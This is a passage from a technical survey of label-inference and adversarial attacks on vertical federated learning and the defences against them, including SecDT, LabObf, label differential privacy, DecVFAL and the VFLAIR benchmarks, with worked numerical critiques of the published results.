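If samples of one class have different disguised labels, they should be harder to group. *Training on Fake Labels* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes SecDT, which trains the joint model on $K$ fake classes instead of the $k$ true ones. The active party secretly divides the fake classes into $k$ pools of equal size, one for each true class. Before training, it gives each sample a random fake class from the pool for its true class.

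To get a prediction, the active party adds up the probabilities in each pool. Suppose "ill" has fake classes 2, 3 and 5, "healthy" has 1, 4 and 6, and the model outputs

$$(0.30,\ 0.20,\ 0.20,\ 0.05,\ 0.20,\ 0.05).$$

The most likely fake class is 1, which belongs to "healthy". But the totals are 0.60 for "ill" and 0.40 for "healthy", so the prediction is "ill". Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.8% with this conversion and 66.5% without it.

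SecDT also scales every gradient in a batch to the same length, which removes the differences that the norm attack uses. It adds noise to the labels to hide $K$. Jiang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that clusters the gradients into different numbers of groups and picks the number that fits best. The attack usually found $K$ without the noise but rarely with it.

On Criteo, the norm attack and the cosine attack reached AUCs of 0.52 and 0.56 under SecDT, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Model completion still reached 0.63. The results were nearly the same on Avazu, another advertising dataset. SecDT adds about 11% to the training time. According to the abstract, SecDT reduced the AUC of four attacks on Avazu by about 0.45, but that can't match these results. The four attacks averaged 0.57 under SecDT, so their average without it would have been above 1, the highest possible AUC.

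Model completion was the hardest attack to stop. On the two advertising datasets, the other attacks weakened quickly as the number of fake classes rose to 8, while model completion held steady until there were 20. It also withstood label noise up to a level of 0.4, and noise above 0.5 noticeably harmed the joint model.

This is expected because the choice within a pool is random and unrelated to the features, so the joint model can't learn to predict it for new samples. At best, it can recognise the true class and divide the probability evenly over that class's pool, so the bottom model still has to separate the true classes.

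Model completion scored only 13.3% on CIFAR-10, which is surprising because the joint model reached 84.8% with embeddings from a passive party that held all the features. Those embeddings must contain a lot of information about the labels, so a stronger attacker, or one with more auxiliary labels, would probably do much better. An attacker could also cluster the gradients by fake class and use auxiliary labels to identify each cluster. This would require at least $K$ labels instead of $k$, making the attack harder but still possible.

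### LabObf: several soft labels per class

He et al. criticise the autoencoder for keeping the boundaries between classes. Their method, LabObf, treats a label as a number and gives each class several values that alternate with those of the other classes. "Healthy" might become 0.0 or 0.6, and "ill" 0.3 or 0.9. If the joint model predicts 0.55, the nearest value is 0.6, so the patient is classified as healthy.

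Unlike in SecDT, the joint model can learn which value to predict. Each party adds a column of random numbers between 0 and 200 to its features, and the passive party reports its numbers to the active party. A sample gets its class's first value if its two numbers add up to 200 or less, and the second value otherwise. The passive party's embeddings stayed close to the original classes when only the active party had such a column, and became mixed only when both parties had one.

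He and colleagues tested LabObf against model completion with 90 to 200 auxiliary labels. Epsilon is a synthetic benchmark, Bank covers whether customers took out a deposit, CovType covers forest types, and Fault covers fault types. The "own features" column gives the baseline for an attacker that uses its auxiliary labels and features but not the trained bottom model. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

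| Data (classes) | Joint model | Joint model, LabObf | Attack, no defence | Attack, own features | Attack, LabObf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon (2) | 77.9 | 73.2 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 50.4 |
| Bank (2) | 86.9 | 85.3 | 59.6 | 55.3 | 52.4 |
| CovType (7) | 76.9 | 68.2 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 43.7 |
| Fault (3) | 82.9 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 69.0 | 60.2 |

LabObf pushes the attack below the baseline on all four datasets, which He and colleagues present as a strength. But an attacker can always reach the baseline using its own features, so the useful protection is only the difference between the undefended attack and the baseline, which ranges from 1.8 points on Epsilon to 5.2 on Fault. On every dataset except Bank, the joint model loses more accuracy than this difference. On CovType, the active party loses 8.7 points of accuracy to remove a 3.2-point advantage.

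Training took 28% longer on CovType and more than five times as long on Epsilon, where He and colleagues also doubled the number of passes through the data. He and colleagues recommend two values per class because using three or four lowered the joint model's accuracy without making the attack much harder.

They chose to disguise labels partly because a passive party can manipulate defences that depend on its embeddings. They demonstrated this on distance correlation by adding four numbers to each embedding, chosen to cancel the correlation that the defence measures. On Epsilon, distance correlation had reduced the attack's accuracy from 62.7% to 51.4%. The extra numbers raised it to 59.0%, slightly below what the attacker could achieve with its own features.

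LabObf also depends on a random column that the passive party controls. The passive party has a reason to report its numbers honestly during training, because false ones reduce the joint model's accuracy on Epsilon to about 50%. After training it no longer has that reason, and it could run its bottom model with its random number set to 0 for every sample. The two numbers would then never add up to more than 200, so every sample would correspond to the first value for its class. With only one value per class, the embeddings might separate the classes again. He and colleagues assume an attacker that uses ordinary model completion, so their results don't rule this out.

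### LADSG and Casper

*LADSG* takes its soft labels from a teacher, a small model that estimates how likely each class is for a given sample. The active party keeps the teacher's $k$ most likely classes. It gives the top one a weight of $1-\varepsilon$, divides $\varepsilon$ equally among the others, and trains the joint model on these soft labels. Samples of the same class can therefore get different soft labels, depending on which other classes the teacher ranks highly.

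The table shows the trade-off on CINIC-10 under an active attack, in per cent.

| $k$ | $\varepsilon$ | Weight of top class | Weight of each other class | Joint model | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 71.2 | 35.6 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 65.8 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 59.3 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.213 | 37.4 | 14.7 |

In the last row, the top class has less weight than the four alternatives, so the joint model learns to favor wrong answers. Only the first row has a modest loss of accuracy, and there the attack still recovers over a third of the labels. *LADSG* reports that the accuracy of the passive model completion attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 76.3% to 24.8%.

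It is unclear which attack the CINIC-10 figures describe. The active attack scored 63.8% with no defense, but supposedly scored 96.5% when the active party sent 75% of gradient values. Fu and colleagues saw similarly high figures under compression for the direct attack, not the active one.

*LADSG* also replaces each gradient with a random vector that resembles it. The active party draws values from a normal distribution, checks their similarity to the original, and arranges them in the same rank order as the original's entries. This preserves the position of the smallest entry, which in a system without a top model would often still indicate the teacher's preferred class early in training. The tests all use a top model of three or four layers, where the problem doesn't arise in this form.

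The final component is an anomaly filter that discards gradients above a fixed length, meant to catch passive parties that amplify their gradients. But in ordinary vertical training, a passive party sends only embeddings, so the active party would have no amplified gradients to inspect. The three components together raise training time on CIFAR-10 from 52 to 58 seconds per pass.

In *Casper*, Shen, Meng and colleagues (2026) combine label disguise with changes to the embeddings. They describe this combination as a confounder, a term from causal analysis for something that influences two quantities, here embeddings and labels, and so obscures the direct link between them. A further step balances training between the active and passive parties to preserve accuracy. According to the abstract, Casper significantly outperformed current defences on four datasets, but the abstract gives no figures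 to compare with those of the other methods.

### Disguises fixed in advance

In adversarial training, the active party would run a simulated attack throughout joint training and change the disguise whenever the attack succeeded. The autoencoder, SecDT, LabObf and *LADSG* don't do this. In all four, the active party fixes the rule for disguising labels before joint training begins. Liu and colleagues train their encoder, but its loss has no term for an attacker. *LADSG* draws new gradients in every round, but accepts or rejects them by similarity, not by how well an attack on them would work.

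A fixed disguise takes less compute and can't overfit to one simulated attacker, but if an attack succeeds, as model completion does against the autoencoder, nothing in the training corrects the disguise. The active party could avoid relying on particular attacks if it had a disguise with a proven limit on what any attacker can learn.

### Label differential privacy

Differential privacy provides such a limit. As Jin, Rachuri and colleagues explain in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, it ensures that any one individual's participation has little influence on what is released. Label differential privacy applies this idea to labels only. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in a single label, and let $M$ be the whole training procedure, including every message the passive party receives. Then $M$ is $\varepsilon$-label differentially private if, for every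 set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the setting in *LADSG*.)

The simplest way to achieve this is randomised response. Before training, the active party keeps each label with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other $K-1$ classes, chosen at random. With two classes and $\varepsilon=1$, it keeps a label with probability $2.718/3.718\approx0.73$ and flips it with probability 0.27. A recorded "ill" is then $0.73/0.27\approx2.7$ times as likely if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy, which is exactly the permitted factor $e$.

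Differential privacy also still holds after any later processing, as Jin and colleagues note. If the active party uses only the randomised labels from then on, the guarantee covers every gradient, every embedding and the trained bottom model. It holds against attackers with unlimited computing power and any number of auxiliary labels. But the active party must draw the random labels only once. If it drew new ones in every round, an attacker could combine information from the rounds, and the values of $\varepsilon$ would add up. The guarantee also doesn't cover the replacement attack, which corrupts the joint model without learning anyone's label.

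Disguising labels can greatly reduce accuracy. With two balanced classes and $\varepsilon=1$, estimating how common a label is takes about 4.7 times as many samples as with true labels. With ten classes, the active party leaves only 23% of labels unchanged at $\varepsilon=1$. Leaving 73% unchanged would require $\varepsilon\approx3.2$, which raises the permitted factor $e^\varepsilon$ from 2.7 to about 24.

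He and colleagues add that random flipping works poorly on unbalanced data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have a disease. At $\varepsilon=1$, about 73 of them keep the label "ill", but about 2,660 healthy people get it too, so fewer than 3% of those labelled "ill" have the disease. Training can correct for the known flipping rate, but He and colleagues say this doesn't fully remove the damage and is hard to do with many classes.

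The guarantee limits how much the training reveals about one person's label beyond what the attacker could work out from everyone else's. The attacker's accuracy can still exceed 73%. If the passive party is already 90% sure from its own features that a customer will default, the odds are 9 to 1. Seeing that customer's randomised label could raise them to about 24 to 1, or 96%.

Joint training can also make the features more informative. Suppose 1,000 customers have nearly identical payment histories and 950 of them default. After randomisation, about 708 have the label "default". The joint model can still learn that such customers usually default, and so can a passive party that completes its bottom model. If that party guessed "default" for all of them, it would be right 95% of the time. Changing any one customer's label would hardly affect this pattern, so label differential privacy allows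 the joint model to learn it. This may help explain why, in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, random flipping protected labels less well than potential energy loss at equal test accuracy.

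## The computing cost of adversarial training across parties: DecVFAL

A passive party can also attack the finished model by sending a false embedding when the parties make a prediction together. Label differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the attacker isn't trying to learn anyone's label. The usual defence against altered inputs is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but it becomes slow when several parties each run part of the network. DecVFAL, a method presented at NeurIPS 2025, speeds up this training.

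### One party steering the prediction

In *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues study a passive party that wants the joint model to give a particular answer, such as approving a loan it should refuse. This attacker sees the model's predicted probabilities and can query it several hundred times while preparing the attack. In a stronger setting, the attacker also knows 1% of the samples with its target label and interferes with training so that the top model responds more to its embeddings.

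In the stronger setting, an attacker with only 10% of the features made the model give the answer it wanted in nearly 90% of attempts on a two-class task. The paper's section on defences gives a figure above 99% for company bankruptcy records with the same share of features. Without interfering in training, the attacker needed more than 30% of the features to reach about 99% on the two-class tasks. Photographs were harder to attack. With half of each CIFAR-10 image, the attacker succeeded nearly 60% of the time, or over 90% if it had interfered with training. Success also depended on the classes. With 30% of each image, the attacker could get a horse classified as a deer 87% of the time but almost never as a car.

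When the attacker kept its 10% share of the features, spreading the rest over more parties made the attack stronger, probably because no honest party dominated the prediction any longer. By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that label inference gained nothing when images of handwritten digits were split among ten parties. An active party that brings in more partners to protect its labels may therefore make its predictions easier to manipulate.

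*Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* criticises most earlier attacks for needing queries, complete test samples or labelled images from the training domain, and proposes a more practical one. *When Adversarial Example Attacks Meet Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) reports simulations in which federated models were more robust than non-federated ones. Both could be right, since an attacker who controls one party's features can alter less of the input than one who controls them all.

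Qiu and colleagues rejected adversarial training as a defence because it needs every party's cooperation, including the attacker's, and they judged the computation and communication impractical for businesses. They tested two less demanding measures instead. Normalising the embeddings cut the attack's success on the bankruptcy data from over 99% to 30% when the attacker had a tenth of the features, but an attacker with more than half the features still succeeded. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons in the top model, stopped their strongest attack on images, but mainly because it severely reduced the joint model's accuracy.

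### Eleven exchanges instead of one

With the notation used earlier for vertical training, adversarial training on inputs becomes

$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K} L\big(F(G_1(x_1+\delta_1),\dots,G_K(x_K+\delta_K)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta_k$ is the change to party $k$'s features, within a fixed limit. To find a harmful change, party $k$ needs the gradient of the loss with respect to its own features. By the chain rule, this is

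$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_k}=\Big(\frac{\partial H_k}{\partial \delta_k}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial H_k}.$$

Party $k$ can compute the first factor from its bottom model. The second factor depends on the labels, the top model and the other parties' current embeddings, so it has to come from the active party.

Each step of gradient ascent therefore requires a full exchange, in which the passive parties send embeddings and receive gradients. Ten steps require ten exchanges, and training on the altered features requires one more. This makes eleven exchanges per batch, compared with one in ordinary training.

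Much of the time adversarial training takes across parties may be spent waiting for messages. Qiu and colleagues use batches of 256, so one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 196 exchanges in ordinary training, at one per batch. If a round trip between two companies takes 50 milliseconds, ten passes involve 98 seconds of waiting, not counting computing time. With eleven exchanges per batch, the wait grows to about 18 minutes.

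Horizontal learning avoids this problem because each client has a full copy of the model and all the features of its own samples. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022) puts the computation for seven steps on half of each batch at about 4.5 times that of ordinary training ($1+0.5\times7$), with no extra communication per round. In vertical learning, altering only half the batch would halve the extra data sent but still require seven extra exchanges.

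Adversarial training can also need more rounds. In *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021), with five clients holding differently distributed data, ordinary training converged within 300 rounds and adversarial training took about 800. If the number of rounds grew in the same proportion in vertical training, the parties would need about 29 times as many exchanges in total.

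### Reusing old gradients

Man, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Vertical Federated Adversarial Learning Through Decoupling Layer-Wise Dependencies*, designed DecVFAL to reduce both the exchanges and the waiting. Its first idea is to separate the clients' bottom modules, the parts of the network directly involved in altering the features, from everything above them. A party can then take several steps with an old gradient from above. The abstract doesn't give the exact schedule, but in outline a batch works like this:

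1. The parties make one exchange, and each passive party stores the gradient $\partial L/\partial H_k$ it receives.
2. Each party changes its features several times. It recomputes its own part of the chain rule at every step but reuses the stored gradient.
3. The parties make another exchange to refresh the gradient, then continue changing their features.
4. After the last change, they train the joint model on the altered features.

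With ten steps and a refresh after the first five, the parties need two exchanges to alter the features and one to train, for a total of three instead of eleven.

The second idea, decoupled parallel backpropagation, shortens the time needed to compute each delayed gradient. In ordinary backpropagation, gradients travel from the output layer to the input layer, and each layer must wait for the layers above it. Huo, Gu and colleagues (2018) call this wait backward locking and remove it by splitting a network into modules that work at the same time, each using an older gradient from the module above. If three modules each take one second, the ordinary backward pass takes three seconds per batch. In parallel, the modules can finish a batch every second once the pipeline is full, but the lowest module's gradient is two batches old. DecVFAL applies the same principle when generating adversarial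 examples.

### What an old gradient can miss

Delayed gradients save time but can weaken the simulated attack. Suppose parties A and B each have one number and send it unchanged as their embedding. The top model multiplies the two numbers and predicts "positive" if the product is above zero. For a positive sample with the values 0.2 and 0.5, the attack tries to lower the product. Each party may move its number by 0.1 per step, for five steps.

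| Exchanges used to alter the features | A's number | B's number | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original sample) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 (same gradient for five steps) | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 (refreshed after three steps) | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.12 |
| 5 (new gradient at every step) | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.15 |

At first, both parties should lower their numbers. Once A's number is negative, B should raise its own, because a larger positive number makes the product more negative. With a single gradient, B doesn't learn of this change and keeps lowering its number, so the product ends at zero, on the decision boundary, instead of well below it. Refreshing the gradient once recovers most of the lost strength.

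The example exaggerates the interaction between the parties. If the top model only added the two numbers, the directions would never change and an old gradient would work as well as a new one. But vertical learning is most useful when the parties' features complement each other, and some of those cases involve interactions like this one. A weaker simulated attack matters because the trained model may then fail against a stronger one, as Tramèr and colleagues warn.

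### The convergence result and the speed-up

Man and colleagues prove that DecVFAL converges at a rate of $O(1/\sqrt K)$, the same as standard vertical training. $K$ is presumably the number of training iterations, as is usual in such results. For neural networks, a rate like this normally bounds the average squared length of the gradient, so quadrupling the number of iterations halves the bound.

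The abstract doesn't list the theorem's assumptions. Proofs of this type usually assume that the loss has a smoothly changing gradient, that random variation between batches is limited and, when gradients are delayed, that the delay is bounded. For min-max training, they often also assume that the loss has a single peak within the attacker's allowed changes, which may not be true for a neural network. The rate describes how quickly training converges, so it doesn't show how many altered inputs the finished model will classify correctly, even when all the assumptions hold.

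According to the abstract, DecVFAL achieves "competitive robustness" and a speed-up of about 3 to 10 times in experiments. The abstract gives no figures for clean accuracy or accuracy under attack, and it doesn't identify which datasets had the largest and smallest speed-ups. It is therefore hard to weigh the speed-up against any loss of robustness.

Counting exchanges gives a partial check on the speed-ups. If ten-step adversarial training takes eleven times as long as ordinary training, a threefold speed-up would cut that to 3.7 times as long, and a tenfold speed-up to 1.1 times. Even with a single gradient for all ten steps, the schedule above needs two exchanges instead of eleven, a 5.5-fold reduction. A tenfold speed-up would also need savings from parallel processing, or a comparison with a slower baseline that takes more steps.

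A follow-up, *CE-VFAL* (Man, Fang and colleagues, 2026), aims to reduce communication. It also keeps most of the steps on the clients, but replaces the gradient with an estimate based on differences in the loss. Changing the embedding slightly changes the loss, and several such differences show roughly which way the loss rises. Each difference is a single number, whereas a gradient has as many numbers as the embedding. The estimates introduce error in addition to that caused by the delay. The abstract reports robust performance and much less communication, again without figures.

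### Which attackers the training covers

Adversarial training prepares a model for changes within a fixed limit, but not all attackers in vertical learning stay within one. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, study an outsider who intercepts messages between the clients and the server. The attacker can tamper with only a certain number of clients at a time and learns which ones to target. The attacker can change each number in the embeddings by at most a fraction $\beta$ of their range, to avoid a simple check for unusual values. If the values run from −1 to 3 and $\beta=0.1$, the largest change is 0.4. Training on altered features could plausibly help against such an attacker if the alterations change the embeddings by similar amounts.

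The malicious party in the study by Qiu and colleagues has no such limit. It can replace its entire embedding, even with one from a genuine sample of another class. The top model then receives two believable embeddings that disagree, and Qiu and colleagues point out that with two parties there is no way to tell which is false. A top model could learn to give less weight to any one party, but it would lose accuracy whenever it needed that party's features. DecVFAL doesn't solve this problem. It addresses their objection about the computation adversarial training requires, but not the one about cooperation. A malicious party could skip the feature changes during training, and the active party sees only embeddings.

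The active party could avoid relying on the others by altering the embeddings after it receives them. It has the top model and the labels, so this would need no extra exchanges. The bottom models would get less protection, because the simulated attack would no longer search for small feature changes that greatly alter the embedding.

### Extra gradients and label secrecy

Robustness to altered inputs doesn't imply robustness to false labels, and adversarial training on altered inputs gave erratic results in Bal and colleagues' label poisoning tests. Neither abstract by Man and colleagues reports a test with poisoned labels or a label inference attack. Adversarial training may even make label inference attacks more effective. Fu and colleagues found that gradient noise strengthened their attack, and they suspected that the noise had an effect like adversarial training.

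The extra exchanges may also leak labels, though this is inferred from how the method works and has not been tested. Each of the eleven gradients for a sample depends on the same label. In a system without a top model, one gradient already reveals the label, so the other ten add nothing. But if the active party hides labels by adding fresh noise to each gradient, the extra gradients help the attacker, who can average them to reduce the noise. In the one-dimensional Marvell example, averaging eleven gradients would raise the leak AUC from 0.64 to about 0.88 within a single batch, if the underlying gradient stayed the same.

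In practice, the gradients would change with the features, which could make the labels easier to infer. The simulated attack raises the loss, which pushes the prediction away from the true label. If a positive sample's predicted probability falls from 0.5 to 0.3, its error $p-y$ moves from −0.5 to −0.7, farther from the errors of negative samples.

By the same reasoning, DecVFAL should leak less than ordinary adversarial training because it sends fewer gradients. With three exchanges instead of eleven, the leak AUC in the example would be about 0.73. Randomised response avoids the problem if the active party randomises the labels only once.

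Sending loss differences, as CE-VFAL does, doesn't necessarily hide the labels either. Wang et al., in *Secure and Fast Asynchronous Vertical Federated Learning via Cascaded Hybrid Optimization*, train the clients with gradient estimates made from such differences to avoid sharing internal information. But in a system without a top model, raising the score for class $i$ by a small amount $h$ changes the loss by about $h(p_i-y_i)$, which is negative only for the true class. For the patient with the gradient $(0.2,\ 0.5,\ -0.7)$, raising the third score by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.007, while raising either of the others increases it. A passive party that saw these differences for individual samples could read the label as easily as from the gradient. Averaging the differences over a batch would make this harder.

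*Decoupled Vertical Federated Learning for Practical Training on Vertically Partitioned Data* (Amalanshu, Sirvi and Inouye, 2024) uses "decoupled" to mean a more complete separation. Each party trains on a local objective that needs no labels, such as compressing and reconstructing its own features. Amalanshu and colleagues designed the method to survive crashes, and claim immunity to gradient-based attacks as a side benefit. With faults, it reached 97.58% on an MNIST task, against 96.95% for the best alternative. Adversarial training can't adopt this separation completely, because finding the most harmful change to a party's features requires some signal about the joint model's loss, which depends on the labels.

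## How the defences fare under common tests

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks, data and settings for testing it, so their results are hard to compare. Two benchmarks, from 2022 and 2024, tested several defences against the same label inference attacks, but neither included adversarial training. A 2026 study questioned whether the attacks are as strong as they seem.

### VFLAIR

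In *VFLAIR*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran eleven attacks against eight defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE, a collection of tagged web photographs. Six of the attacks infer labels: the norm and cosine attacks, the direct attack, gradient inversion, and passive and active model completion with four auxiliary labels per class. The other five reconstruct features, plant a backdoor or disrupt predictions. The tests involved two parties, both of which held features.

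Zou and colleagues mention adversarial training as a published defence, with ResSFL as an example, but class it as a way to protect features. It is not among the eight defences they tested against the attacks. Those eight include gradient noise, compression, distance correlation, the confusional autoencoder and mutual information regularisation, which penalises embeddings for carrying information about the label.

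Each defence gets a score that combines privacy and accuracy. If $a$ is the attack's success, $m$ the joint model's accuracy with the defence and $m^*$ its accuracy without, the score is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac12(m-m^*)^2}}.$$

Scores range from 0.5 for the worst possible defence to 1 for a perfect one. A defence scores 0.59 if the attacker recovers every label and the joint model loses no accuracy.

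The formula treats zero attack success as ideal, but an attacker who guesses among five equally common classes is right 20% of the time. A defence that reduces the attacker to guessing without lowering the model's accuracy therefore scores 0.876. For the norm and cosine attacks, success is measured by leak AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, so the same result scores 0.739. A defence can score higher only by making the attacker do worse than chance, and an attacker who notices can exploit that.

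The table gives average scores on NUS-WIDE in a system without a trainable top model. The two-class column covers the norm and cosine attacks, and the five-class column covers the other four attacks.

| Defence | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, no accuracy lost | 0.739 | 0.876 |
| Autoencoder with discrete gradients | 0.667 | 0.866 |
| Mutual information regularisation | 0.736 | 0.856 |
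| Mixing in other classes' gradients | 0.739 | 0.841 |
| Distance correlation, strong | 0.764 | 0.841 |
| Gaussian gradient noise | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| Laplace gradient noise | 0.739 | 0.818 |
| Gradient compression | 0.740 | 0.806 |
| Autoencoder alone | 0.686 | 0.782 |
| Distance correlation, weak | 0.650 | 0.634 |

Most of these defences reduce the two-class attacks to about chance. Across all types of attack, Zou and colleagues favour mutual information regularisation and the two kinds of noise. They also found distance correlation largely effective against model completion, but Tan and colleagues found that it either gave little protection or made the joint model useless. The strength setting may explain part of this disagreement.

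The active party's own features may explain more of the score. Suppose that on NUS-WIDE, where the joint model reaches 88.7%, the active party could reach 80% alone. A defence that made the passive party's embeddings useless would reduce the attacker to guessing and lower accuracy by 8.7 points, for a score of 0.866. That equals the best five-class score in the table, although the passive party would be contributing nothing. Ruling this out would require a comparison with the active party's solo accuracy.

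Two design choices also reduced leakage without any defence. Systems with one trainable layer on top were less vulnerable than systems with none, and systems in which the parties took five training steps per exchange were less vulnerable than those in which they took one. The second result is consistent with the concern that more gradients give the attacker more evidence.

### Subtracting what the attacker already knows

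*A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier benchmark, handles the baseline better. It defines leakage as the attacker's result minus what the attacker could have achieved without the joint training. For attacks on gradients, the baseline is random guessing. For model completion on neural networks, it is a model the attacker trains from scratch on the same auxiliary labels.

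They convert leakage and lost performance, both in percentage points, into marks from 0 to 5:

| Mark | Leakage | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Up to 5 | Up to 0.5 |
| 4 | 5–10 | 0.5–1 |
| 3 | 10–15 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 15–20 | 2–4 |
| 1 | 20–25 | 4–6 |
| 0 | Over 25 | Over 6 |

A defence gets the lower of its two marks, so good accuracy can't make up for a serious leak. Kang and colleagues try several strengths of each defence, take the most successful attack in each group, and report the best mark. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but the marks show which defences fail completely.

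The next table gives results for an unbalanced two-class version of NUS-WIDE, where both parties have features and the active party has a top model. The gradient columns show the result of whichever attack did better, norm or cosine. Some defences needed a different strength against model completion, so the table lists performance loss twice.

| Defence | Loss, gradient test | Leakage, gradients | Loss, completion test | Leakage, completion |
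|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 23.8 |
| Gradient compression | 0.2 | 38.9 | 0.2 | 19.6 |
| Discrete SGD | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| max_norm | 0.7 | 9.9 | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| Laplace noise | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 13.2 |
| Equal Gaussian noise | 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 9.8 |
| Marvell | 1.0 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 19.9 |

Marvell removes most of the leakage through gradients but barely affects model completion. Its noise averages to zero, so over many batches the bottom model can still learn to separate the classes. The other defences generally showed the same pattern, and Kang and colleagues conclude that model completion is the hardest attack to prevent and needs its own defences.

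On CIFAR-10, the model completion attack caused a label leak of 31.0 points without a defence. Laplace noise reduced the leak to 1.2 points but lowered the joint model's accuracy by 4.6 points. When the passive party held all the features, the leak was 42.8 points, and even noise that lowered accuracy by 25.1 points only reduced it to 14.3. The paper therefore advises against systems in which the active party has no features.

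The benchmark also helps clarify the conflicting reports about max_norm. On Criteo, where Han and Guan measured a leak AUC of 0.92 under max_norm, the benchmark's norm attack exceeded chance by only 5.9 points (an AUC of about 0.56), while its cosine attack exceeded chance by 22.3 points. This supports Li and colleagues' view that max_norm works against the norm attack, and their warning that other attacks may break it.

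The results also depend on the task. On the BHI tissue images, model completion leaked only 5.1 points with no defence, which earned a mark of 4. Fu and colleagues had reported a strong attack on the same collection, but much of its success may have come from the attacker's own images, a contribution they did not subtract. The two papers use different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

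These results are from 2022 and 2024. VMask and SecDT came later, and neither benchmark includes GAFM or potential energy loss, so the finding about model completion applies mainly to defences that use noise, compression or disguised labels.

### Later benchmarks

*VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan et al., 2025) includes adversarial training among nine defences for language models split between a client and a provider. The client holds the text and the labels, while the provider runs most of the network and is the attacker. Adversarial training can protect the client's first layers against text reconstruction, or its last layers against label inference. Both label attacks in the benchmark, gradient inversion and the norm attack, use gradients, so stopping both wouldn't show that adversarial training also stops model completion.

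The *MARS-VFL* benchmark brings together data from practical applications. Most tests cut photographs in half or divide the columns of a table, because few public datasets come from organisations that hold different features of the same people. Using practical data should make the attackers' features more realistic, which matters because those features strongly affect how well label inference works.

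### New labels for the same pictures

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues (not the team behind the autoencoder) argued that the success of existing attacks is largely an illusion. Pictures of cats resemble each other more than they resemble pictures of lorries. A bottom model that learned only the structure of the pictures would therefore produce embeddings that match the labels, and an attacker could recover the labels even though the model had never learned them.

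One test kept the pictures but merged their classes into new ones that match the pictures' natural groups less well. Each dataset got three new tasks with progressively fewer classes. One CIFAR-10 task has five classes, such as "transport" for aeroplanes and ships and "pet" for cats and dogs, and one MNIST task has two, odd and even digits. The joint model's accuracy stayed within two points of its original value.

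The published attack accuracies fell steeply. The table gives percentages for the original task and the new task with the fewest classes. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains 43 types of German traffic sign. Clustering sorts the embeddings into groups and names each group.

| Data | Completion, original | Completion, new | Clustering, original | Clustering, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
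| MNIST | 93.9 | 18.7 | 85.5 | 17.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.6 | 15.3 | 18.7 | 10.9 |
| CINIC-10 | 26.8 | 16.3 | 13.8 | 10.8 |
| SVHN | 64.5 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 9.6 |
| GTSRB | 64.7 | 7.3 | 36.3 | 4.4 |

Liu and colleagues adjust the accuracies for the new tasks because guessing is easier with fewer classes. They divide each accuracy by the new task's guessing rate and multiply it by the original task's. For odd and even digits, they divide by 50% and multiply by 10%, so a perfect attack would score 20%.

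The 18.7% for MNIST therefore corresponds to an actual accuracy of about 93%, almost the same as the 93.9% on the original task. An ordinary accuracy of 18.7% would also make little sense with two classes, because an attacker who reversed every answer would be right 81% of the time.

A fairer comparison measures how much of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy the attacker closes. If guessing is right 50% of the time, an accuracy of 75% closes half the gap. The paper's text gives the number of classes for the two tasks below, so their accuracies can be converted this way. All figures are percentages.

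| Task and attack | Original accuracy | New accuracy, converted | Distance covered, original | Distance covered, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even, completion | 93.9 | 93.3 | 93 | 87 |
| MNIST, odd or even, clustering | 85.5 | 85.0 | 84 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes, completion | 29.6 | 47.0 | 22 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes, clustering | 18.7 | 34.6 | 10 | 18 |

On this measure, the MNIST attacks weaken somewhat and the CIFAR-10 attacks improve. The clustering result on MNIST counts against the paper's explanation. A 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 1, so clusters based only on appearance would not separate odd digits from even ones. If the attack sorted the embeddings into two groups, its 85% accuracy means the bottom model had learned a good deal about the new labels.

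Some of the decline is real. Clustering's score on SVHN falls from 20.5% to 9.6%, close to the 10% that guessing scores on this scale however many classes the new task has. The paper also reports results below guessing on GTSRB, but the lowest figure there is 4.4%, and guessing among 43 classes scores 2.3% on the same scale. The experiment shows that some attacks depend on how well the labels fit the features, but not that label inference generally fails when they fit badly.

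### Where the information argument goes wrong

Liu and colleagues support their account with a proof about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about a label $Y$ and $H(Y|T)$ is what remains after seeing a layer's output $T$, then

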